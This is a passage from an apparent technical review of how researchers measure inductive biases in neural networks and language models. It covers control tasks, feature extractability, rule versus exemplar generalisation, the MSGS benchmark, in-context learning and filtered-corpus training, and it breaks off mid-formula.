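Before calling a result a preference, researchers need to check that the model learned the training task, that it can represent both features, and that it can learn either rule when the data require it.

New ambiguous examples test whether a model has learned the training task. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, excluded text classifiers that scored below 80% on such examples. Accuracy on the training examples also distinguishes a model that learned nothing from one that learned the examples but not the rule.

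In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers to work out whether a hidden half of the digits in an 18-digit binary string contained an odd number of ones. After 10,000 training steps, accuracy on new strings was close to chance, at 0.54 for networks with 2,400 training examples and 0.50 for networks with 80,000. The networks with less data had memorised their training examples, scoring 0.99 on them, while the networks with more data scored only 0.51 on theirs. When Paren trained the networks with more data for 100,000 steps, they reached 1.00 on both the training examples and new strings. A failed control therefore shows only that the model cannot learn the rule with that amount of training.

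To find out whether a model represents a feature, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the network's internal activity. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) warns that a probe may score well even on random labels or on a network with random weights, because the probe itself does some of the learning. A feature that a probe can detect may also have little effect on the model's behavior. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) compared probes with direct questions about the same features of a problem. Probes recovered some features that the models did not reliably state when asked, but for other features the direct answers were more accurate.

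A control task avoids much of this difficulty by training the model as in the main experiment, but on data where only one feature predicts the label. Warstadt and colleagues discard a model's results for any feature on which its control correlation is below 0.7. McCoy and colleagues' four unambiguous training sets served a similar purpose for whole rules. The control's test sentences should be as unfamiliar as those in the main test. Otherwise, a model could pass the control but fail the main test because the main test's sentences are new.

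### Is the preferred feature just easier to extract?

A model that passes every control could have learned either rule, but one may have been much easier to learn. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether this difference in difficulty predicts which rule the model chooses.

Lovering and colleagues started from a puzzle about BERT, an early pretrained transformer. After fine-tuning on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT treated "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge", apparently because the sentences share all their words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy. The researchers suggested that a model can contain a feature but still rely on a surface cue because the feature is too hard to extract.

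They measured extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels for a set of sentences to a receiver who already has the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave the correct label.

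Suppose the first block has 100 labels, each with two equally likely values, so each label takes 1 bit to encode. If the feature is easy to learn, the classifier may already give the correct label a probability of 0.9 throughout the second block. Those 100 labels then take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 115 bits across both blocks. If the classifier has learned nothing, the second block takes another 100 bits and the total is 200. A short description length means that the model learns the feature quickly and accurately. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that this method suits fine-tuning because it requires no separate estimate of the network's complexity.

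Lovering and colleagues divided the description length of the surface cue by that of the intended feature. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. They then trained models on data in which the two features always occurred together, and added disambiguating examples that had the surface cue without the intended feature.

In a synthetic version, an LSTM classified sequences of ten numbers, and the surface cue was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, both features were about equally easy to learn, and replacing 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples with disambiguating ones eliminated errors. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its description length was 398,000 bits, about 1,000 times that of the surface cue, and the network kept making errors even when disambiguating examples made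 up a large part of the data. That length was also about twice the number of bits needed to send the 200,000 labels without any classifier, because classifiers trained on the early blocks of data overfitted. The result is therefore close to the border between preferring the surface cue and being unable to learn the intended feature.

The main experiment used English sentences and 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the surface cue was whether the noun before the verb was singular. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of disambiguating examples that gave near-perfect test results. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was easier relative to the surface cue, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained transformer. When the intended feature was the easier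 one, T5 used it even without disambiguating examples. The pattern was less clear for an LSTM with older word vectors. It could learn the intended feature in isolation in only 11 of the 20 pairs, so its use of the surface cue in the other nine is weak evidence of a preference.

Ease of extraction is part of a model's inductive bias, so a preference that these results help explain is still an inductive bias. But the results limit how far a researcher can generalise from one pair of features. A model that chooses subject agreement over a hard surface cue may choose an easy one over agreement, so a claim that the model favours grammatical rules in general needs tests with several surface cues of different difficulty. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes the choice, which would require changing how extractable a feature is and seeing whether the preference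 changes.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later found a similar tendency when models learn from rewards. Prompts are harder to study this way, and Si and colleagues say that extractability is not straightforward to define for in-context learning.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned description length into a prediction of when a network will switch features. In their account, a learner acts as if it were minimising

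total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained

where N is the number of training examples. If a simple rule costs 100 bits plus 0.5 per example, and a complex one costs 1,000 bits plus 0.05 per example, the complex rule becomes cheaper after 2,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, in which a digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the label. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. If two rules fit the training data equally well, their costs per example are the same and the simpler rule stays cheaper however large N becomes. This agrees with the earlier calculation in odds, where ambiguous examples left the learner's initial leaning unchanged.

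Near the switching point, the networks used both features at once. An intermediate score can therefore come from a model that weighs the two features against each other, as well as from the behaviours in the table above.

No measure of ease holds for all learners. Paren found that transformers coped better than simpler networks with features that predicted the label unreliably, but worse with complex features, although the transformers were also about 35 times larger. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), researchers steered a network towards either of two images shown side by side by changing its activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. Measured ease can also depend on the data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used a related measure called availability, which rose as a surface cue became a better predictor of the correct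 label and missed a second cue that the network learned later. It is safer to measure each feature on a separate task where it predicts the label perfectly, so that a difference in ease does not simply reflect how well each feature predicts the label.

### Rules or similarity to examples

All these scores are based on the assumption that the model chooses between rules. It may instead compare each new item with the training examples and copy the label of the most similar ones. Dasgupta and colleagues call this exemplar-based generalisation and designed a test that distinguishes it from a preference for one feature.

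Suppose colour decides whether an object is a "dax" or a "fep", and the test item is always a green circle. The learner sees one of three training sets.

| Training set | Dax | Fep | Learner that uses the simplest rule | Learner that uses overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamonds | purple circles | depends on preferred feature | depends on preferred feature |
| Zero shot | green diamonds | purple diamonds | dax | dax |
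| Partial exposure | green diamonds | purple diamonds and purple circles | dax | undecided |

Cue conflict is the familiar ambiguous design. In partial exposure, the learner has seen both diamonds and circles called "fep", so shape cannot be the rule and the green circle must be a dax. For a learner that relies on similarity, the label is still ambiguous, because the green circle has the colour of one group and the shape of the other.

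The two measures are

feature bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

Accuracy here means following the feature that decides the label. Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the exemplar measure on statistical models whose behaviour they already knew. The measure was zero for a linear classifier, which applies one rule everywhere, and high for a Gaussian process, which predicts from nearby examples. Small neural networks fell in between.

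They then trained an LSTM to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. After cue conflict, its accuracy was 19.7%, a feature bias of −0.3, so it relied mostly on the word. When no training review contained "film", it scored 84% on reviews with the word. With partial exposure, where "film" appeared in half the reviews of one sentiment and none of the other, accuracy fell to 30.1%, an exemplar bias of 0.54. Although the network could judge sentiment, and sentiment alone would have fitted all its training data, it also used the word.

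Partial exposure creates a correlation between "film" and sentiment, and the network's sensitivity to correlations might explain the drop. But in experiments with points on a plane and photographs of faces, Dasgupta and colleagues found a much smaller drop or none when they used training sets with the same correlation but different combinations of features. A harder problem is that the two biases are related. Across pairs of facial features, exemplar bias was larger when the irrelevant feature was easier to learn, so part of the 0.54 probably reflects how easy it is to detect "film". Some exemplar bias remained, though, even when the two facial features were equally easy to learn.

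Newer results show that transformers can do more than generalise by similarity to their training examples. Both kinds of network in Paren's experiments learned the odd-or-even rule for 16-digit strings from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, and applied it perfectly to new ones. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests a similar rule, in which a cell's next value depends on whether its neighbourhood contains an odd or even number of ones, and leaves one pattern out of the training data. Changing any single cell reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite value, and the paper proves that several standard similarity-based methods must get it wrong. A two-layer transformer reached up to 100% accuracy on the missing pattern, and the researchers found the exact odd-or-even calculation in its weights.

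## Testing pretrained models by fine-tuning and by examples in a prompt

A network that starts from random weights has only the bias built into its architecture and learning algorithm. A pretrained model also has a bias learned from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on ambiguous data and then testing it measures the two biases together.

In terms of odds, the posterior odds from pretraining become the prior odds for the new task. Suppose a network's design favours a surface cue over a grammatical feature by 20 to 1, and pretraining then shifts the odds towards the grammatical feature by a factor of 60. The network begins fine-tuning with odds of 3 to 1 for the grammatical feature, and ambiguous examples leave them there. The test finds a preference for grammar, but it can't reveal that the design favoured the surface cue. (The factor of 60 is a loose analogy, because ordinary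 text contains no evidence about what the labels in a later task will mean. Pretraining makes some features more prominent than others.)

Researchers can separate the two biases by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the earlier training. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers strongly preferred linear rules, and attributed the models' success on grammar benchmarks mainly to huge training sets. Later work found exceptions. For example, DuSell and Cotterell's plain transformer preferred the hierarchical rule on German questions. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) cites fine-tuning studies in which pretraining on large corpora gave models a bias towards syntax, and this bias was stronger in deeper models.

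*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* measures how much of a learned bias carries over from one language to another. The researchers trained small transformers on 50 million tokens in a first language, then on 50 million tokens of English without the sentences that support the hierarchical rule for verb agreement. For half the models, the first-language text included many sentences supporting that rule. When the first language was also English, this evidence raised accuracy on English minimal pairs from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain was 1.7 points when the first language was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese.

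The bias seems to depend on shared vocabulary. When the researchers replaced every English token with an unfamiliar one in the second stage, the gain from English to English fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Keeping only 1,000 tokens in common brought it back up to 5.8. But the researchers froze the transformer layers during the second stage, which limited the model's ability to adapt to new symbols. The differences between languages also did not replicate on a second, smaller set of minimal pairs.

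### The MSGS benchmark

Warstadt and colleagues built the best-known test of learned bias, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). It has 20 ambiguous tasks in which models sort sentences into two classes, one task for each pairing of four linguistic features with five surface features.

| Kind | Feature | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Has an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept | The cats meow |
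| Linguistic | Has an adjective | Lincoln was tall | Lincoln was president |
| Linguistic | Has the control construction | Sue is eager to sleep | Sue is likely to sleep |
| Linguistic | Main verb ends in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring | Cats who are eating mice purr |
| Surface | Begins with "the" | The cat chased a mouse | A cat chased a mouse |
| Surface | Is longer than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse | The cat meowed |
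| Surface | Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse | That cat chased a mouse |
| Surface | "The" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse | A cat chased the mouse |
| Surface | Is in title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse | The cat chased a mouse |

In the control construction, the subject has a role in both parts of the sentence. In "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", Sue has a role only in the sleeping, because "likely" describes the whole event.

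A program generates the sentences for each ambiguous task in sets of eight. This full set is from the task that pairs the form of the main verb with the presence of "the":

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
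| Inoculation | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no |
| Inoculation | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | no | yes |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |
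| Check | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | yes | yes |
| Check | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. | no | no |

Every sentence contains exactly one verb in "-ing", so a model can't solve the linguistic task by detecting that ending. It has to identify the main verb.

The test and check sentences come from different templates than the training sentences. Classifiers trained and tested on the same templates can score perfectly even when the labels are random, because they memorise the templates. For features that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, Warstadt and colleagues also used different words in training and testing.

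The check sentences are ambiguous, like the training sentences, and show whether the model can classify sentences from the new templates correctly. In this set they also help detect whether the model has learned a third rule, "the first verb ends in '-ing'". This rule fits both training sentences and gives the same answer as the rule about "the" on both test sentences. A model that had learned it would appear to be following the surface cue, but it would get both check sentences wrong. Warstadt and colleagues made such a rule harder to learn by varying the position of the clauses across templates.

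### Representing a feature and preferring it

MSGS also has nine control tasks, one for each feature. Warstadt and colleagues had planned more linguistic features but dropped several that their models could not learn. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only the model with the most pretraining could learn.

They tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Twelve were their own, three for each of four amounts of pretraining text: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model at three learning rates on the nine control tasks and on four versions of each ambiguous task, for a total of

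13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471 runs.

Most models scored close to the maximum on most control tasks, even after little pretraining, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the control construction. Warstadt and colleagues discarded runs in which the model had failed the relevant control (a correlation below 0.7). In the remaining runs, every model except RoBERTa-base still mostly followed the surface features. RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic features, but still chose the surface ones much of the time.

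So the models could use the linguistic features with much less pretraining text than they needed to prefer them. The amount needed for the preference is less certain than the figure of 30 billion words suggests, because no model was trained on an amount between 1 billion and 30 billion. Only one model was trained on 30 billion words, and its text included news and web pages, while the other twelve had only Wikipedia and books. The kind of text may explain part of the difference.

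The choice also depended heavily on the surface cue. Most models ignored sentence length and followed the linguistic feature. Models followed title case much more often, and the two cues based on the presence and order of "the" fell in between. When the cue was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature, even though the cue predicted every training label.

### Inoculation as a finer scale

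If two models both score −1, inoculation can show which is closer to switching to the linguistic rule. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set (10, 30 or 100 of 10,000 sentences) with disambiguating examples labelled according to that rule. They then looked for the share at which models began to choose the linguistic rule more often than the surface one across the 20 tasks.

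| Pretraining text | Disambiguating examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | more than 1% |
| 10 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words | already partway through the switch at 0% |

The ranking follows the amount of pretraining, which the plain ambiguous test could not have shown for the smaller models. But the steps are too coarse to separate models pretrained on 10 million words from those pretrained on 100 million.

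These averages combine very different tasks. When the rival features were irregular verbs and title case, RoBERTa-base needed ten disambiguating sentences to adopt the linguistic rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case but never adopted the linguistic rule. A model can therefore give up one rule without learning the other, so researchers need to check for both.

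The number of examples needed also depends on how quickly a model learns from them. A fast-learning model with a strong surface bias could switch after as few examples as a slow-learning model with a weak one. Inoculation measures how hard it is to change the model's choice, which is what matters to someone preparing training data, but it measures the prior odds only indirectly.

### MSGS in the BabyLM challenge

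The largest later use of MSGS was in the first BabyLM challenge, a 2023 competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child hears before adolescence. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 162 models. The organisers kept MSGS hidden until two weeks before the deadline to stop teams from tailoring their models to the test. They used a reduced version, which *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) describes as having five control tasks and six ambiguous ones.

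The table gives two averages for some of the entries and for two models with far more pretraining. The first average covers only the six ambiguous tasks, and the second is the overall MSGS score in the challenge's main results.

| Model | Pretraining text | Ambiguous tasks | Overall MSGS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | −0.37 | 0.24 |
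| OPT-125M, the organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | −0.39 | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 | 0.58 |

Three of the five models preferred surface features, although the overall scores make all five appear to prefer linguistic ones. This is probably because the overall score averages all 11 tasks, including the controls. For the two columns to agree, the controls must have averaged between 0.76 and 0.99, which is plausible. For two smaller entries, *Mini Minds* (2023) reports control scores above 0.9 for every feature but one. Control tasks measure ability, so averaging them with the ambiguous tasks hides the preference that MSGS was designed to measure.

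Even the average over the ambiguous tasks hides large differences between them. Llama 2 scored 0.93 when the control construction competed with the presence of "the", but −0.96 when the form of the main verb competed with the order of "the" and "a". Another entry, Boot-BERT, scored 0.96 for the main verb against word order and −0.99 for the main verb against the presence of "the". The linguistic feature was the same in both of Boot-BERT's tasks, so the difference in its scores came from the competing cue.

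RoBERTa-base did worse here than in the original study, perhaps partly because the reduced set left out sentence length, the cue that models most readily ignore. More surprisingly, ELC-BERT and Contextualizer scored above zero after training on 100 million words, while Llama 2 did not. *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023) introduced ELC-BERT, which changes how the layers of a transformer combine the output of earlier layers. Contextualizer uses an ordinary corpus but changes how it groups and orders the training samples. Both results suggest that a bias towards linguistic features doesn't require billions of words. However, there are so few ambiguous tasks that a reversal on one of them can move the average by about 0.3.

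The challenge later dropped MSGS. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) lists a test of world knowledge as the hidden task for text models. The 2026 tasks, described in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), cover grammar, knowledge, language understanding and similarity to human readers.

*More Room for Language* (2024) also used MSGS to compare pretraining methods, with 20 runs for each pair of features. Models that could retrieve related text during pretraining relied more on irregular verbs and less on the presence of "the" than ordinary models did, but they also relied more on sentence length.

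### Rival features in a prompt

The BabyLM organisers first tried MSGS with examples in the prompt, but their baseline models often scored no better than chance, so they switched to fine-tuning. Larger models can learn a task from examples in a prompt, so the same test can be run on them without changing their weights.

In January 2023, Si and colleagues ran their test with film and restaurant reviews on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Davinci was only pretrained, while Text-Davinci-002 had further training to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples, eight for each label, and two features predicted the labels equally well. They drew three sets of examples for each pair of features and tested the models on 1,200 disambiguating items.

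The four tasks were judging sentiment, spotting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. In each, the default feature was the one the dataset was made for, and the alternative was something like topic, length, punctuation or overlapping words. Both models had a strong bias toward sentiment over the alternatives, but neither had a clear bias on toxic comments. On the other two tasks, which used pairs of texts, Davinci tended to follow the alternative feature and Text-Davinci-002 tended to follow the default. Instruction training may explain that difference, but the two models also had different pretraining data.

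Si and colleagues then tried four ways of steering the models towards a chosen feature:

- Label words: replace 0 and 1 with words such as "negative" and "positive".
- Instruction: state which feature to use.
- Explanation: add a sentence to each example saying which feature decided its label.
- Disambiguating examples: replace half the examples with ones that only the chosen feature fits.

The table gives the percentage of test items on which the model followed the chosen feature, averaged over tasks.

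| Method | Davinci, default | Text-Davinci-002, default | Davinci, alternative | Text-Davinci-002, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanation | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Disambiguating examples | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

(The columns for the default feature leave out sentiment, which the models already followed almost every time.)

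Instructions worked only for the model trained to follow them. The result in the bottom row is harder to explain, because eight of the 16 examples contradicted the default feature. A learner that chose whichever rule fit the examples better would have followed the alternative almost every time, but Text-Davinci-002 followed it on about half the items. By contrast, in MSGS, ten sentences among 10,000 were sometimes enough to change what RoBERTa-base learned from fine-tuning.

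When label words named something familiar, they could influence a model more than disambiguating examples did. On one task, the alternative feature was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction. Label words raised Text-Davinci-002's use of that feature from 29% to 96%, while disambiguating examples raised it to 66%. When the alternative was sentence length, label words slightly lowered its use. Si and colleagues suggest that prompts may work partly by helping a model recognise a task it already knows, rather than by teaching it a new one. If so, a prompt test measures which tasks a model recognises most readily as well as how it generalises from examples.

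*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that had to infer a rule, such as addition, from several examples, one of which was wrong. The researchers suspect the models represent both the true rule and the one the wrong example suggests, but sometimes fail to select the right one. The position of the wrong example in the prompt also affected the result, although the order of the examples carried no information about the rule.

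### Grammar from eight examples

Mueller and colleagues put the question and tense tasks from McCoy and colleagues' experiments into prompts. Each prompt had up to eight examples that fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule, and each test had 100 items. They tested models including versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM, and Meta's Llama 2.

These models had already seen plenty of direct evidence for the hierarchical rule, so the test shows only whether they apply it to a task that a simpler rule would also explain. Most of the models did well on new ambiguous sentences, but they differed widely on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

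Model size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 with extra training on code, did significantly better on questions than a Llama 2 model twice its size. A GPT-3.5 version pretrained on code did better than the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Mueller and colleagues conclude that training on code helps models generalise by structure, but the commercial GPT models differ in many undisclosed ways, so the comparison between them is suggestive at best.

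They also asked models to write out a sentence's grammatical structure before answering. For questions, this tended to raise accuracy on ambiguous sentences but not on disambiguating ones, so testing only on ambiguous sentences would have overstated the benefit. In most errors, the models moved the affirmative auxiliary ("have" rather than "haven't") regardless of its position in the sentence. Researchers would have missed this third rule if they had scored every wrong answer as linear.

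### Learning from context and from weights

The difference between eight contradictory examples in a prompt and ten in a training set raises the question of whether learning from a prompt and learning from training data have the same bias. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, using Dasgupta and colleagues' partial exposure design. In this design, a learner that uses the simplest rule calls the green circle a "dax", while one that goes by overall similarity is undecided between "dax" and "fep".

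Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on abstract versions of the coloured shapes. They represented each feature as a string of numbers so that neither feature was easier to detect. To test learning from weights, they kept each object's label the same throughout training and made the other examples in the input irrelevant. These networks always followed the simplest rule.

To test learning from context, they trained networks on sequences in which the labels changed every time, so the networks had to get the labels from the examples in their input. They then gave the partial exposure examples as context to these networks, which produced the equivalents of "dax" and "fep" equally often. The networks were not choosing at random, because the sequences also included a third label, which random choice would have produced just as often.

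Networks can solve the first set of sequences either by relying on similarity or by finding a rule. That training was therefore ambiguous, and the outcome reflects a built-in bias towards similarity when learning from context. Training networks instead on sequences that only the simplest rule could solve removed this bias, and the networks then applied such rules to new examples in context.

Chan and colleagues then tested pretrained language models on words for colours and shapes, with nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion parameters generalised partly by rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion generalised almost entirely by similarity. Making the small transformers larger had no such effect, so the researchers suggest that models learn from natural language to look for rules in context, but only if the models are large.

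The result for weights may not hold for all networks, since similarity seemed to influence the LSTM that Dasgupta and colleagues trained on film reviews.

### Later comparisons on matched data

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same information given either through fine-tuning or in a prompt. One of the datasets describes fictional celebrities. For some, the name always comes before the description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."), while for others both orders occur. The model then has to name celebrities from the first group when given their descriptions.

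Two rules fit this training set. One is that a name and a description belong together in either order, and the other is that a name can follow a description only if it has followed one before. The model was right almost every time when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning, because it then always chose names that had followed a description in training.

The gap was smaller when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge about invented animals and objects. Fine-tuning then led to some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts supported them. Lampinen and colleagues also closed much of the gap by prompting a model to write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training data, then adding these to the fine-tuning set. The added reversals are disambiguating examples, so the improvement came from changing the evidence and doesn't show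 what the model would do without them.

Fine-tuning does better than examples in a prompt on other tasks. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used both methods to teach artificial languages to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 1,024 example strings. They checked whether each model gave valid strings a higher probability than slightly altered, invalid ones. Fine-tuning usually gave better results on the language the model had learned, and the two methods did equally well on related languages. The choice of symbols in the language affected learning from a prompt but not fine-tuning.

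To compare the biases of fine-tuning and learning from examples in a prompt, Ghosh and colleagues correlated the probabilities that a model gave to the same strings after each. The correlation was high when the model had only partly learned the language and fell as the model improved. This suggests that the two methods start with similar biases and then diverge, but a correlation can't show which rule the model learned by either method. Identifying the rule would require testing strings for which rival rules make different predictions.

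Researchers can also study the bias of newer models with numbers, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 points from an unknown function and asked for the value at a new one. They compared the answers with the predictions of several statistical models, each assuming a different degree of smoothness. The answers were most probable under the statistical model that assumed the roughest functions, which looks like a bias towards roughness.

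Akata and colleagues then ran the same analysis on a statistical learner they had built to favor smooth functions, and it too appeared to prefer rough ones. Models that assume roughness make vaguer predictions, so a wide range of answers is probable under them. After the researchers corrected for this, smoother functions fitted Qwen's answers better in some cases, though the answers still suggested functions that vary over short distances. Without this check, the researchers could have attributed their score's bias toward rough functions to Qwen.

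They also fine-tuned the models on smooth functions, updating only a small set of added weights. Afterwards, the models' answers to new prompts were much more probable under the assumption of smoothness. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the models' bias when learning from a prompt.

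## Removing evidence from natural text

Neither fine-tuning nor a prompt can reveal what a language model would have learned if its pretraining text had contained no direct evidence. To find that out, researchers remove the evidence from the text and train new models from scratch. The method takes six steps:

1. Define the direct evidence, by stating which sentences count as examples of the construction under test.
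2. Write a filter, a program that finds these sentences in the corpus.
3. Check by hand for sentences that the filter misses.
4. Remove every match.
5. Train models on the remaining text, with several seeds.
6. Train the same models on a corpus of equal size that keeps the direct evidence, and compare the results.

What the experiment can show depends on what counts as direct evidence. For yes-no questions, Yang and colleagues count any question whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" They leave simpler questions in the corpus, along with statements that have the same kind of subject. Both may help a model work out the rule, but they count as indirect evidence.

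Filters for natural text usually search automatic parses, and parsers make mistakes. Researchers therefore tend to write filters that remove too much, because removing a harmless sentence loses only a little training text, while missing a sentence that contains the construction falsifies the claim that the model never saw it.

### Fifteen filters on Wikipedia

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 15 areas of English grammar in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. One test pair is "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". The filter for this test removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase. The training data still contains plain subjects that agree with their verbs, and prepositional phrases attached to objects. A model has to combine these two kinds of evidence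 to get the pair right.

The starting corpus was 3.05 million sentences from Wikipedia. The filters removed between 0.01% and 18.5% of them, and the researchers then cut each of the 16 corpora, including the unfiltered one, to about 2.44 million sentences. They trained LSTMs and transformers of nearly equal size on each corpus with five seeds, for a total of 160 models.

Patil's (2024) thesis on the same experiments, *Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, gives the accuracy for each test. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with the acceptable option first in each pair.

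| Evidence removed | Test pair | LSTM, before and after | Transformer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a prepositional phrase | A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear | 81.3, 58.1 | 82.1, 74.2 |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | Only/Even Bill would ever complain | 98.4, 91.5 | 92.4, 63.1 |
| "There are many" and similar phrases | There aren't many/all lights darkening | 96.5, 80.1 | 95.3, 83.2 |
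| Pronoun subjects after "that" | Tara thinks that she/herself sounded like Wayne | 100, 99.9 | 100, 99.2 |
| "Ever" and similar words in questions | Should I ever join?/I should ever join | 26.8, 21.8 | 37.0, 28.8 |

The top three rows show some of the largest drops, and most tests changed far less. After filtering, average accuracy on the tests that matched each filter was 66.7% for LSTMs and 68.8% for transformers, which is not a significant difference. The transformers were clearly better at predicting ordinary text, but this did not make them significantly better at using indirect evidence. Neither architecture was consistently more robust. On subjects with a prepositional phrase, the LSTMs lost 23 points and the transformers lost 8, but on "only", the LSTMs lost 7 and the transformers lost 29.

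A small drop in accuracy after filtering is good evidence of generalisation only if the model had learned the construction with the full corpus. Both architectures scored well below 50% on "Should I ever join?" even before filtering, so we can infer little about indirect evidence from the modest decline afterwards. The pronoun test is more informative because accuracy was perfect before filtering and stayed above 99% afterwards.

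Patil and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of the two sentences in each pair and found that filtering generally narrowed the gap between them. Accuracy can miss this change, because a model that strongly favoured the acceptable sentence could lose much of its margin and still get the pair right.

Three of the 15 filters remove a construction only when it contains words from the test. One removes "those horses" but leaves "those products", because "horses" is in the test and "products" is not. A model that passes the test has extended a familiar pattern to words it had not seen in that pattern, which is a smaller step than applying a rule to a type of sentence it has never seen.

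To check for misses, Patil ran each filter on the acceptable test sentences, all of which it should remove. The filters removed every sentence in nine of the 31 test sets and at least 92% in the rest. However, the test sentences are short and built from templates. A parser may do worse on Wikipedia's longer sentences, so the filters could miss a larger share there.

### A rare construction and its relatives

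Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, went further with a single construction, as in "a beautiful five days". The construction is unusual in English because "a" goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number. Their filter found 2,448 examples in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, about 0.02% of its utterances.

To estimate how many examples the filter missed, they ran a much looser search for "a" or "an" followed later by a number and a plural noun, and sorted the results by hand. The final filter caught 17 of the 18 genuine examples in the last sample. They also tested whether a few hundred misses would matter. In one version of the corpus, they replaced 300 examples with the same words in an ungrammatical order, as if a filter for that order had missed them. This hardly changed the results, so a similar number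 of missed examples probably cannot explain what the models learned about the real construction.

The test compares each phrase with four faulty versions. One swaps the adjective and the number ("a five beautiful days"), and the others drop the article, the adjective or the number. The score for a phrase is

score = (1 / length) × log [P(phrase given the preceding words) / P(phrase from word frequencies alone)]

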